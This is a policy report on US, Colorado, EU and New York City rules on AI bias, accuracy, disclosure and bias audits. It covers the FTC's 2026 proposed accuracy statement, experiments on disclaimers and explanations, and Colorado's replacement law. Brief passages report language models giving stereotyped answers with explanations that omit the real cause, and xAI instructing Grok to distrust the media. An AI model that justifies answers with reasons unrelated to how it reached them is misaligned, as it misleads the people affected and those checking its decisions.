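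A government may generally choose what it buys. The three digital rights groups accept that the purchasing order "may well be permissible", though they oppose nearly everything that followed. They complain that its list of objectionable ideas, including critical race theory and systemic racism, comes from one side of politics. The order also stated that the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market.

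Executive Order 14365, which the president signed on the same day that the budget office issued its guidance, targeted state regulation of AI. Section 7 required the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission to issue a statement explaining when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law notes that the agency had no discretion over whether to issue it. Section 8 called for a bill in Congress to override conflicting state laws.

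The order gave the FTC 90 days to issue a policy statement, according to Moriarty's *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026), but the agency took 202. After a 2 to 0 vote, it released its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 1 July 2026 and accepted comments until 31 July. The Federal Register still listed the document as a proposal at the end of August, and no final version appears to have been issued by early December 2026. Even a final version would not directly bind anyone. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), a briefing by the law firm BCLP, describes a policy statement as normally the least binding guidance an agency can give, though companies read one closely because it indicates whom the agency may sue.

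### The Commission's argument

The proposal rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by lawyers at Covington, sets out the reasoning, which has four steps:

1. AI companies promise accurate, objective and useful answers, both in their advertising and by selling AI as a tool for solving problems.
2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect a system to pursue their own aims, as well as the technology allows.
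3. A company that deliberately steers answers towards some other aim, without telling users clearly, may deceive them.
4. A state law that makes a company do this conflicts with the FTC Act, so the federal law prevails.

The Commission does not treat ordinary errors, such as invented facts, as deception, because they result from the limits of the technology. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, it also accepts that a system may balance accuracy against brevity or clarity, and that users sometimes ask for fiction. A company can avoid a charge of deception by disclosing its aims, but not in the small print. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) explains that the more an aim would surprise users, the more prominent and persistent the notice has to be.

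The theory is appealing. If a company sold a chatbot as impartial and secretly instructed it to favour one candidate, few people would object to an agency stepping in, and users could hardly detect the instruction themselves. FTC (2026), the agency's press release, describes the targets as companies that distort answers "to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives". But the proposal extends the same reasoning to companies that never promised impartiality, and to changes that many users might welcome.

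To win a deception case under its 1983 policy, the agency must show that a claim, omission or practice was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices.

Cases are harder when an advertisement only implies a claim. In the best-known example, Kraft advertised that each of its cheese slices contained five ounces of milk. The Commission found that this implied each slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk, when about 30% of that calcium was lost in processing. A court upheld the finding in 1992 without requiring a consumer survey. Sayyed (2026) concludes from the case that the Commission may rely on its own reading only when an implied claim is reasonably clear from the advertisement itself, and otherwise needs outside evidence of how consumers understood the advertisement.

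AI advertising doesn't promise neutrality nearly as clearly as Kraft's advertising promised calcium. Sayyed objects that the proposal combines different companies' marketing into one promise for the whole industry. The three digital rights groups point to a footnote in the proposal that quotes xAI selling Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers" and Anthropic selling Claude as trained "to be safe, accurate, and secure". A declined request would surprise someone who chose Grok to avoid filters more than someone who chose Claude for its safety.

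The first step of the argument also treats "accurate" and "objective" as the same thing. But the reward models that researchers trained to prefer true statements also came to favour left-leaning ones. A developer that found the same lean in a chatbot could keep it, along with whatever accuracy the training had produced, or remove it and risk losing some of that accuracy. The proposal would do little to help the developer choose, because the agency expects consumers to want both accuracy and objectivity.

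### What consumers expect

The second step is a claim about consumers, so evidence from consumers could test it. The Commission's figure on how rarely people check AI answers does little to test it, because people may find checking not worth the trouble. The three digital rights groups object that the proposal cites no surveys, studies of consumer understanding or complaints.

The Commission's critics use equally indirect evidence. The Lawyers' Committee cites polls by YouGov, Gallup and others in which Americans say they distrust AI or worry about it. Distrust doesn't refute the Commission's claim, because someone who fears that a chatbot makes mistakes may still expect it to aim for accuracy. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, cites a British survey in which 91% of adults said AI should be developed and used in ways that treat people fairly. This shows what people want, whereas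 deception law is concerned with what they assume companies already do.

Most of the British people who had used chatbots for political information considered them neutral. This is some of the best evidence for the Commission's view, though it appears in none of these filings. But Americans of both parties saw a slant when researchers asked them to look for one, which suggests that the expectation of neutrality is neither universal nor very firm.

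None of these studies asked the question that matters for the proposal, which is whether people would feel misled to learn that a developer had adjusted a model for a particular purpose. A better survey could show one group a real advertisement for a chatbot and another group the same advertisement without its claims about accuracy. Both groups would then say whether they expected the developer to have done each of the following:

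- corrected the model for racial bias
- blocked instructions for crimes
- favoured the company's own products
- favoured a political party

The difference between the groups would measure what the advertisement conveyed, not what people already believed. The answers might well differ from item to item. If most people assumed that a developer corrects for racial bias but were shocked to hear that it favours a political party, only the political steering would deceive them, and there would be no general expectation of "objectivity" to enforce.

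The ACLU bases its argument on the proposal's own text. The Commission concedes that reasonable consumers do not expect an AI system to produce content that the Constitution clearly leaves unprotected. The ACLU argues that unlawful discrimination is unprotected, so consumers do not expect it either, and a company that prevents it has not violated their expectations. This argument works for plainly illegal discrimination, but it is weaker where a company goes further than the law requires, for example by evening out every difference between groups, since customers might not expect that.

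### Is the untuned model the truthful one?

The third step relies on the premise that the model was accurate before the developer steered it, which the proposal never defends. Executive Order 14365 makes the same assumption when it describes state laws as altering outputs that were "truthful".

A chatbot has no such starting point. Before tuning, a model may ramble without stopping, and the tuning that makes it useful involves choices about which answers are better. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), a law firm's critique, argues that the statement misunderstands how companies build AI and what "accurate" means. The three digital rights groups add that a single statement can be accurate or inaccurate, but that calling a whole chatbot accurate makes no more sense than calling a search engine's ranking accurate. That goes a little too far, because a model that gets 95% of factual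 questions right is more accurate than one that gets 60%, even though no such score exists for essays on gun control.

A hiring tool is a fairer test of the premise, because an employer can later compare its scores with how people did the job. The ACLU describes a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because the men had looked for work more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Suppose a similar model screens 100 men and 100 women for 100 interviews. Their ability runs from 1 to 100, with one man and one woman at each level, and ability alone determines job performance. The model scores everyone by ability but adds 10 points for applying aggressively, which all the men and none of the women do.

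The 100 highest scores then belong to 55 men, with abilities from 46 to 100, and 45 women, with abilities from 56 to 100. If the developer removes the 10 points, the model picks the top 50 of each. Five women with abilities from 51 to 55 replace five men with abilities from 46 to 50, so each woman's ability is 5 points higher than that of the man she replaces. The correction makes the model both fairer and more accurate. If the developer made the correction to comply with a state law and told nobody, the proposal could still lead the agency to ask whether the correction had suppressed accuracy.

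If the pushier style really is worth 10 points in the job, as it might be in some kinds of selling, the same five men would perform at 56 to 60 and the women who replaced them at 51 to 55. The employer would lose 5 points of performance per replacement because of the correction, and the Commission would be right that the developer had traded accuracy for equality.

A correction's effect on accuracy depends on whether the feature behind the gap predicts performance, so general statements from either side are unreliable. Odette Williamson of NCLC says that removing bias makes systems "more accurate, not less", which is true when the feature doesn't predict performance and false when it does. The order and the proposal overgeneralize in the other direction. Gemini's images of Vikings show that a correction can reduce accuracy, but not that corrections usually do.

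The records an employer uses to judge accuracy may be biased. If managers have underrated women, a model trained to predict managers' ratings will underrate them too, and it will look more accurate than a corrected model when the employer compares both with the old ratings. A regulator who wanted to know which model suppressed accuracy would need a measure that the managers had not influenced, such as sales or error rates, and often there isn't one.

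The exception for ordinary errors also gives vendors a reason to leave bias uncorrected. Two vendors might sell the same flawed screening model and both discover that it marks women down for no good reason. One leaves it alone, and the other quietly fixes it. As long as neither has advertised its product as unbiased, the first can call the flaw a limit of the technology, while the second has deliberately steered its outputs and so has more to explain, even though it did the better work. The second vendor could disclose the correction, but it would then reveal a problem that its rival keeps quiet about.

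One of the proposal's supporters supplies evidence against the premise. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, calls the proposal "an important step". FDD worries about foreign propaganda in the text that models learn from and retrieve. It cites a May 2026 study in Nature, which found that LLMs give more favourable coverage to countries that suppress the press, and its own finding that American models draw disproportionately on state-aligned media when they answer questions about international conflicts. FDD's explanation is that state media publish a great deal and do not charge readers, while many independent newspapers do.

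If that is right, the untuned model is already slanted, and a developer who wanted accurate answers about Russia would have to steer it. FDD doesn't draw this conclusion. It asks the Commission to require a label when an answer relies on a hostile government's media, and to treat records of where a model's data came from as support for claims of accuracy. A label identifying a source is easier to check than one describing a company's ideology, although someone would still have to decide which governments are hostile and how much reliance requires a label.

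### Who may decide what is neutral

Many critics of the proposal object less to its view of accuracy than to a federal agency enforcing one, because the First Amendment prevents the government from restricting speech based on its viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to display as protected expression, and wrote that it is "no job for government" to decide the right balance of private opinion. The three digital rights groups argue that a developer's choices about a chatbot's answers deserve the same protection. They ask readers to imagine an agency that required any newspaper with an undisclosed political aim to change its editing or print a permanent disclaimer.

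Free-market groups make the same objection, even though they share the administration's dislike of state AI laws. Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”*, agree that a patchwork of state rules is harmful and want Congress to replace it. But they think the Commission repeats Colorado's mistake. To enforce its policy, the agency would have to decide whether a model's answers match its company's stated ideology, and a future administration could use that power for its own purposes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, credits the proposal with drawing attention to free speech problems in state laws but urges the agency to be restrained about its own authority.

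Purnell and Thierer also compare chatbots with video games, which can promote political values without announcing them. The comparison is not very convincing, because few people turn to video games for advice on taxes or health. Their concern about enforcement is more serious. Comparing a chatbot's answers with an ideology requires a neutral point, which differs between questionnaires, mirrored prompts and user ratings. The Commission concedes in a footnote that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw". Without a clear line from the regulator, a company can't be confident that it is complying, and the cautious response would be to avoid whatever the current administration is likely to dislike.

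The ACLU's filing is the most useful on where the Constitution allows regulation, because it separates speech from conduct. A developer's choices about how a chatbot explains affirmative action are expression, but using the same model to decide who gets an interview or a flat is conduct. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that discrimination in hiring is illegal commercial activity and is not protected as speech.

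This distinction weakens the case for the proposal in two ways. Most of its language concerns ideology in answers, where the government has least power to intervene. Its main example of a harmful state law, Colorado's, concerns decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans, where states have regulated discrimination for decades. The Lawyers' Committee gives the example of software that approves White tenants and rejects similar Black ones, and finds it bizarre to suggest that a company might deceive anyone by fixing it. The proposal doesn't mention such a case, and its drafters might well say they would never pursue one, but its definition of steering doesn't clearly exclude it.

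Disclosure doesn't solve the constitutional problem either. The government can require companies to publish uncontroversial facts about their products. The three digital rights groups think this power might cover a system prompt, which already exists in writing, but not an admission that the company has put ideology before accuracy. Requiring that admission would force a developer that thinks its model is accurate to declare that it isn't.

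### Can the proposal override state law?

The last step of the argument is the weakest. Federal law overrides a conflicting state law if a company cannot obey both or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The proposal asserts that a state law requiring deception would "obviously" conflict with the FTC Act. That is probably true, but critics say the Commission has identified no law that requires deception.

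The proposal's exception for disclosure makes it hard to find a conflict between federal and state requirements. The FTC explains that a company may avoid deception by truthfully stating what its model aims to do. A company that adjusted its hiring model to comply with a state law could therefore satisfy both governments by publishing a clear notice of the adjustment. The requirements would conflict only if the state prohibited the notice.

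The Commission can still argue that state laws obstruct the purpose of the FTC Act. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) identifies the Commission's underlying worry that a developer who might be liable for a customer's discrimination will constrain the model's answers as a precaution. This could happen, and some of those constraints might make a model less useful. But the relevant part of the Act is meant to prevent deception, and a cautious product is not deceptive if its maker describes it honestly.

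Another obstacle is that policy statements do not have the force of law. In 2010 a federal court threw out an order against the internet provider Comcast because the communications regulator had relied on its own policy statement instead of a duty that Congress had given it. The ACLU adds that courts examine the particular state law to decide whether it conflicts with federal law, and do not defer to an agency's bare assertion that it does. Executive Order 14365 seems to reflect this limit, because section 8 calls for a statute from Congress, and there would be little reason to do so if a policy statement could override state law.

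A state attorney general could therefore keep enforcing state law whatever the Commission publishes. The proposal could still affect companies that do not want to litigate the question. The Lawyers' Committee fears that these companies will cut back on checks for discrimination, including those that older civil rights laws encourage, because an FTC investigation is expensive even for a company that wins.

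### A narrower rule

The Commission could act against political steering without any of this, by enforcing the promises that companies actually make. It has brought such cases over a tool that claimed to detect AI-written text, a "robot lawyer" and weapons scanners. The ACLU and the digital rights groups support this kind of enforcement. A case about political neutrality would need an explicit claim, such as "no political bias", and evidence that the product did not match it. The company would have set the standard by making the claim, so the Commission would not have to define neutrality for the whole industry.

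Grok would be an obvious candidate for scrutiny, because xAI marketed it as "truth-seeking" but instructed it in July 2025 to distrust the media. The company posted the instruction on a website for programmers, where few users would have seen it, so the posting would fall well short of the prominent notice the proposal would require. But xAI could reply that it sincerely believes distrusting the media helps Grok find the truth, and "truth-seeking" may be too vague a claim to disprove. According to the three digital rights groups, the FTC had taken no action against xAI over changes to Grok by the end of July 2026.

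## Requiring disclosure, and checking that it works

A company that never advertises its model as neutral breaks no promise when the model turns out to be biased. Disclosure laws try to close this gap by making companies give people information whatever they have advertised. Lawmakers call this transparency, but the word covers four duties, and each could correct a different false belief:

| Duty | False belief it could correct | What people still would not know |
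|---|---|---|
| Say that AI is in use | "A person read my application" | Whether the AI is fair |
| Warn that AI may be wrong or biased | "A machine's answers are accurate and neutral" | Whether this answer is wrong |
| Explain a particular decision | "They must have had the right facts about me" | Whether someone from another group would have got the same result |
| Publish test results | "The software treats men and women alike" | Whether it treated this person fairly |

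The woman who missed an interview with a score of 79 already knew that software had screened her, but she wrongly assumed that a computer has no reason to favour men. Telling her again that AI was involved would not have corrected this assumption. It might have strengthened it, because an AI label can trigger the machine heuristic, and such a label made people defer more in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces.

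Disclosure also depends on people reading, understanding and acting on a notice, as does the disclosure exception in the Federal Trade Commission's proposal. Several experiments have tested whether notices have any effect.

### General disclaimers

In October 2023, researchers showed 508 adults in Germany a conversation in which an invented chatbot, ChatAI, answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of them first read a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its information might be of poor quality. Like the line under ChatGPT's text box, the disclaimer did not point to any particular error.

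The disclaimer had little effect. Ratings of the chatbot's trustworthiness and of the information's credibility fell by less than 0.15 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Perceived objectivity fell by about 0.2 standard deviations, which was statistically significant, but the researchers had decided beforehand to disregard any effect below 0.3. More than half of the participants failed a question about whether they had read anything about the chatbot's sources, though excluding them changed the results little. The chatbot's answers were also correct and uncontroversial, so participants had little reason to be suspicious.

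In a second experiment, 1,059 people read the same information from either ChatAI or a human scientist. Participants rated the scientist as more objective and more trustworthy (5.64 against 5.11 out of 7), although the researchers had expected the machine heuristic to favour the chatbot. In the experiment with faces, by contrast, the human was just another participant. Telling people they are dealing with an AI may therefore lower their trust if they would otherwise expect an expert, and raise it if they would expect an amateur.

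Both the chatbot and the scientist also seemed more objective to participants who saw the text appear gradually, as it does in a chat, than to those who saw it all at once. This effect seemed larger than the disclaimer's. A developer could print a required disclaimer and still have an interface that makes its answers look more objective than they are.

### Warnings about political bias

A more specific warning can change how much a chatbot persuades people. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,144 Americans who each held at least one economic view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Participants rated their agreement with the view from 0 to 4 before and after exchanging three rounds of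 messages with GPT-4.1, which was instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' position.

Before the conversation, the researchers assigned them at random to read one of four things:

| Text before the conversation | Average fall in agreement | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | – |
| A general notice about bias | About the same | None detected |
| A warning that ChatGPT may be biased against the reader's party | 0.93 | 23% |
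| A similar warning, plus facts and a photograph about OpenAI's head, Sam Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The general notice explained that no system can be perfectly neutral and advised readers to treat the answers as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". It changed agreement by only 0.03 points. Given the uncertainty around that figure, the notice could have reduced persuasion by up to about 17%, but both party warnings worked significantly better. The notice may have failed as much because of its content as because it was general. It also mentioned diverse training data, balanced design and companies' efforts to reduce bias, which could easily have reassured readers.

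The party warnings described training data slanted against the reader's party. Republicans read about left-leaning material from the mainstream media and universities, and Democrats read about right-leaning material from cable news and X. In the longer version, Republicans read that Altman had donated to Joe Biden's campaign, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. All the statements about Altman were true. The researchers selected different facts for each party and made both more likely to think that the same model was biased against them.

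Requiring such warnings would be a problem because the effective messages matched what people might be inclined to believe about an opponent, and the two versions pointed in opposite directions. A regulator could not honestly issue both as a finding about the model's overall slant.

The warnings also made people resist answers that most economists would consider correct. In the group with no warning, 34.4% of participants abandoned their original view entirely, compared with 22.1% of those who read the longer warning. In the transcripts, people who read the longer warning wrote more and argued more. A useful warning would make people more sceptical of slanted answers than of accurate ones. The experiment could not measure this because it included no deliberately slanted answers.

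The study adds some evidence on whether belief in AI's neutrality makes it more influential. The researchers varied what people believed about ChatGPT's politics while keeping the model and its instructions the same, and the chatbot was less persuasive when people thought it opposed their party. Perceived neutrality is therefore probably part of what makes chatbots persuasive. But the result comes from one short conversation, and suspecting that a chatbot is a political opponent is different from merely no longer believing it is objective.

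Warnings seem to work best when people can check the answer themselves. They helped in the experiments with tissue samples, where people could count the cells. In the experiment with a flattering chatbot, warning labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. Someone who asks a chatbot whether she was unfair to her sister has no similar way to check its answer.

### When an explanation creates too much trust

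An explanation gives people more information than a warning, but it can make a bad decision more convincing. In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked about 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York flats with a model's help. People who could see exactly how the model calculated its prediction were worse at noticing its large mistakes than those who saw only the result, perhaps because the extra numbers distracted them. In another study from 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

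People may trust an explanation even when it contains no information. Malin Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people a nutrition app that offered real reasons for its recommendations, empty reasons, or no reasons. People trusted the app about as much with empty reasons as with real ones, though the sample was very small.

LLMs can also justify an answer with a fluent explanation that has nothing to do with how they reached it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models questions that invited a stereotyped answer. The models often gave one and justified it with details from the text, without mentioning the stereotype. If an employer asked such a model why it had given a woman 79 points, it might cite a gap in her employment when the real cause was her first name. That explanation would give her a specific reason to think her rejection was fair.

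An employer can check a stated reason by changing the CV and scoring it again. If the score stays at 79 without the gap, the gap was not the reason. If it rises to 80 when a man's name replaces hers, the name affected the score but was missing from the stated reason.

### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

Most of Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. It mainly requires companies to disclose that AI is in use:

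- Developers must make sure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless that is obvious.
- Developers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect its origin.
- Deployers must tell people when they use AI to recognise their emotions or sort them into categories by their biometric data.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

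Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

Article 50 does not require anyone to disclose bias. A developer could know that its chatbot gives worse answers to people who write in African American Language, or leans towards one political party, and still comply by telling users that they are talking to an AI. ChatGPT usually doesn't need to do even that, because users already know. The duty matters more for automated phone calls, where people might mistake the voice for a human's.

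It also would not help a rejected job applicant. Software that scores CVs in the background does not interact with her, so its developer owes her no notice under Article 50. The Act's separate duties for high-risk systems cover hiring, but they have been postponed until December 2027.

### Colorado's 2024 law and its replacement

Colorado first passed a much more ambitious law, the AI Act of May 2024 (Senate Bill 24-205), which covered "high-risk" systems that help decide matters such as jobs, housing, loans and insurance. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) lists the law's main duties as risk management programmes, annual impact assessments, disclosures to consumers and reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Lawmakers postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, and it never took effect.

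Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026. It drops the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments, but keeps duties to inform people and let them challenge decisions. Developers and deployers can still be liable under Colorado's older anti-discrimination laws, and a court would divide the fault between them. But the new law doesn't require employers to test their software for bias, so a company can comply fully without learning whether its model discriminates.

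The law covers automated tools that "materially influence" an important decision, which means that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. From 1 January 2027 a deployer must do the following:

1. Before the decision, give clear notice that it uses such a tool. A prominent public notice or a link close to the application form is enough.
2. Within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. The person must also be able to find out the tool's name, version and developer, and what kinds of personal data it used and from where.
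3. On request, explain how to correct inaccurate personal data.
4. On request, offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The standard for human review is good as written. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must look at the primary evidence, and must not default to the software's output. These requirements address people's tendency to copy a biased AI, which Wilson and colleagues found in their hiring experiment. However, the phrase "commercially reasonable" may weaken the standard, because a company that rejects thousands of people a week could argue that it can't afford to review every rejection.

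The right of correction is also limited, because it covers facts, such as a missing qualification, but not opinions, predictions or scores. The rejected woman could correct the dates of her last job but not her score of 79.

The law excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review. If a care service used the Gemma model that played down women's needs in Rickman's test, it would probably not have to notify anyone, even though the summary could affect how much help a woman received.

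Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The Colorado General Assembly gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming that overseeing schools, landlords, lenders and employers across the state would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

California's rules start on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover only tools that replace human decision-making, whereas Colorado's law covers tools that merely influence it. A Californian employer can therefore avoid the rules if a trained recruiter analyses each score and has the power to change the decision. California goes further in requiring businesses to offer either a way to opt out or a human appeal, but it makes an exception for hiring tools that assess only an applicant's ability and work without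 unlawful discrimination.

### The draft rules

How much Colorado's applicants will learn depends on rules that the attorney general must adopt before 1 January. He filed a first draft on 11 August 2026 (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). The draft would have required employers to give the principal reasons for a rejection, according to *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips. A vague reference to "internal policies" would not have been enough. The firm warned that employers could not use a tool if its vendor could not supply reasons for individual results.

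A revised draft followed on 6 October. Under this draft, a score would count as an influence on a decision if it concerned the applicant, the decision-maker had seen it and the outcome agreed with it, unless the company could show otherwise. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that a recruiter who independently reached the same conclusion as the software would appear to have followed it.

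A recruiter can agree with a program without relying on its score. If each independently rejected 65% of applicants, they would still agree in about 55% of cases (0.65² + 0.35²). But the hiring experiment suggests that recruiters who see a score seldom ignore it, and only the company has the records to show that one did. The draft lets the company show this with evidence of an independent review. An employer could avoid most disputes by having the recruiter record her own judgement before she sees the score.

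The October draft would also let people obtain their final score or ranking. The Chamber opposes this because it might help someone work out how a model operates. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations call the rules a positive step but argue that deployers could still use some provisions to avoid responsibility. The rules were still in draft at a public hearing on 26 October, about two months before companies have to comply.

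### The xAI lawsuit

xAI sued to block the 2024 Act on 9 April 2026. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists its claims, which are that the Act compelled speech and discriminated by viewpoint, regulated companies outside Colorado, was too vague, and denied people equal protection. The US Justice Department joined the case. It argued that the Act compelled and authorised discrimination by race and sex, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) describes.

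No court ruled on these claims before the legislature replaced the Act. *xAI v. Weiser* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the court paused enforcement on 27 April at the joint request of Colorado and xAI. xAI was to file any new motion or amended complaint within 28 days of final rules or a replacement law. In October, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the litigation was continuing. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes that the new law will take effect on 1 January unless the case delays it.

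The replacement removes much of what the lawsuit attacked, including the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, on which the Justice Department's argument largely depended. xAI may also have less at stake, because the new law exempts a general chatbot if nobody sells, configures or intends it for important decisions and its terms of use forbid that use. The company could therefore keep Grok outside most of the law by changing its terms and marketing.

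### Compelled speech, notice fatigue and cost

The free speech objection will probably come up again after this lawsuit, since any disclosure law makes companies say things. Its strength depends on what the disclosure says, because the government has the most freedom to require uncontroversial facts. "Our software scored your application 79, and we interviewed people who scored 80 or more" is an uncontroversial fact, while "This chatbot is biased against conservatives" is a disputed judgement. There is precedent for the first kind, as American lenders have for decades had to give reasons for refusing credit. A general compulsory warning would be easiest to defend, but general warnings are the ones that had little or no effect in the experiments.

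People also stop reading notices that they see everywhere. The German participants had only one disclaimer to read, and more than half could not correctly answer a question about it. This is a good argument against putting the same line under every chatbot answer, and against expecting much from Colorado's link beside an application form. It applies less to a rejection letter, which arrives once and concerns something the reader cares about. Lawmakers worried about fatigue could require fewer notices and put more information in the ones that follow a bad decision.

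The Chamber's complaint about cost is partly justified. Crenshaw points out that the attorney general has published no estimate of compliance costs, and asks for at least 12 months after the final rules. Tracing every data broker behind a vendor's product could be expensive, and most applicants would learn little from it. Human review takes relatively little time because few people ask for it. If an employer rejects 10,000 applicants, 4% request a review and each review takes 15 minutes, the total is 100 hours. If a clearer notice raised requests to 20%, the total would be 500 hours, which a large employer could manage but a small one might not. Charging for reviews would deter the applicants with the least money, so a better way to limit the burden is to help people judge whether they have grounds for one.

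### A notice that an applicant can act on

A typical disclaimer reads "AI can make mistakes. Please check important information." The woman with 79 points has nothing to check and nobody to ask. An employer could send her this instead (the product and the details are invented):

> We did not select you for an interview for the job of purchasing manager. A program called FitRank 3.2, made by Example Systems, scored your CV 79 out of 100, and we interviewed everyone who scored 80 or more. Nobody on our staff read your CV before we rejected it. Two things lowered your score most. Your CV shows no experience with contracts above $500,000, and no work between March 2023 and May 2024. If either point is wrong or incomplete, you can correct it at [link]. You can also ask for a person to reconsider your application, at [link] or [telephone number], by 12 February. The reviewer will read your CV without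 seeing your name or score and can change the decision. We will answer by 26 February and keep an interview place open until then. You can read our latest test of how the program scores different groups at [link]. If you think we discriminated against you, you can complain to the Colorado Civil Rights Division at [link].

This goes beyond the new law, which does not expressly require an employer to volunteer the score, hide the name from the reviewer or keep a place open. Keeping a place open matters because an appeal is of little use once someone else has the job. Hiding the score from the reviewer is the simplest way to stop the reviewer from deferring to it. The link to test results lets the applicant compare them with her own experience. An employer that finds a gap between men and women should correct it as well as publish it.

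### Testing the notice

Before sending the notice, the employer could ask a few dozen people to read it and then say who made the decision, what they could do about it and by when. If many get this wrong, the wording needs more work.

The next step is an experiment with invented applications. Participants imagine that they are the applicant and receive either the generic line, the new notice or the new notice without its reasons. For some, the software has missed a job that appears on their CV. Others have been rejected correctly, and a third group has lost a point because of a woman's name. The results might be:

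| Share asking for a review | Software missed a job | Correct rejection | Lost a point because of her name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic line | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| New notice without reasons | 40% | 35% | 35% |
| New notice with reasons | 60% | 15% | 15% |

In this example, giving reasons helps people spot factual errors and saves the employer many pointless reviews. But it also reduces the share of women who request a review after losing a point because of their names, from 35% to 15%. These women see the same plausible reasons as people the employer rejected correctly, so they cannot tell which group they are in. If a real experiment produced this pattern, the employer would have to look for that kind of bias itself.

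A trial with real applicants could then compare two versions of the notice that both meet the legal minimum. Detecting an increase in review requests from 4% to 8% would take about 550 rejected applicants per version. But requests alone are a poor measure of success, because a confusing notice could also produce many. The employer should also count how many rejections its reviewers reverse, and have them review a random sample of rejected applicants who did not request a review.

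Suppose 1,000 rejected applicants receive the new notice, 80 ask for a review and reviewers reverse 12 of those decisions. The reviewers then read 100 of the other 920 applications and find five more decisions they would reverse. That implies about 46 wrongful rejections among the people who did not ask, though with such a small sample the true number could be from about 15 to 100. If it is 46, the notice led to the correction of 12 of 58 wrongful rejections, or about one in five.

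## Requiring bias audits, and checking that they work

A rejected applicant can rarely detect bias from her own case, but someone who examines many decisions might. An audit rule requires companies to arrange such a review and document the result.

New York City has the longest experience with one. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers certain automated tools for hiring and promotion. Employers that use them must get an independent audit every year, post a summary on their website and tell candidates about the tool. Anyone who writes an audit rule has to make seven choices, and the city made them as follows:

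| Choice | New York City's answer |
|---|---|
| Which systems does it cover? | Tools whose output replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor |
| Who audits? | An independent auditor whom the employer hires |
| What data do they use? | Real applicants' results, which several employers may pool, or test data if there are too few |
| Which measure? | The impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by both combined |
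| What threshold? | None |
| Who sees the result? | The public, in summary |
| What follows a bad result? | Nothing under this law, though other discrimination laws still apply |

The city relies on publicity. Applicants can avoid employers with bad results, and employers have a reason to buy fairer software.

### One set of scores, several verdicts

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women. The rates are 40% and 30%, so the women's ratio is 30/40, or 0.75, which is below the four-fifths guideline of 0.8. The gap of 10 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, because its standard error is only 3 points.

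The same scores can give a different verdict if the employer moves the cut-off. With scores that follow a bell curve in each group, the results would be roughly these:

| Who advances | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500 of 1,000 | 277 | 223 | 0.81 |
| Top 350 | 200 | 150 | 0.75 |
| Top 100 | 62 | 38 | 0.61 |

For tools that give scores, New York's auditors count how many people in each group score above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. In this example, they would publish a ratio of 0.81 even if the employer interviewed only the top 100, a cut-off that gives a ratio of 0.61. When Gaebler and colleagues moved the cut-off in their study of Texas teachers, even the direction of the racial gap changed.

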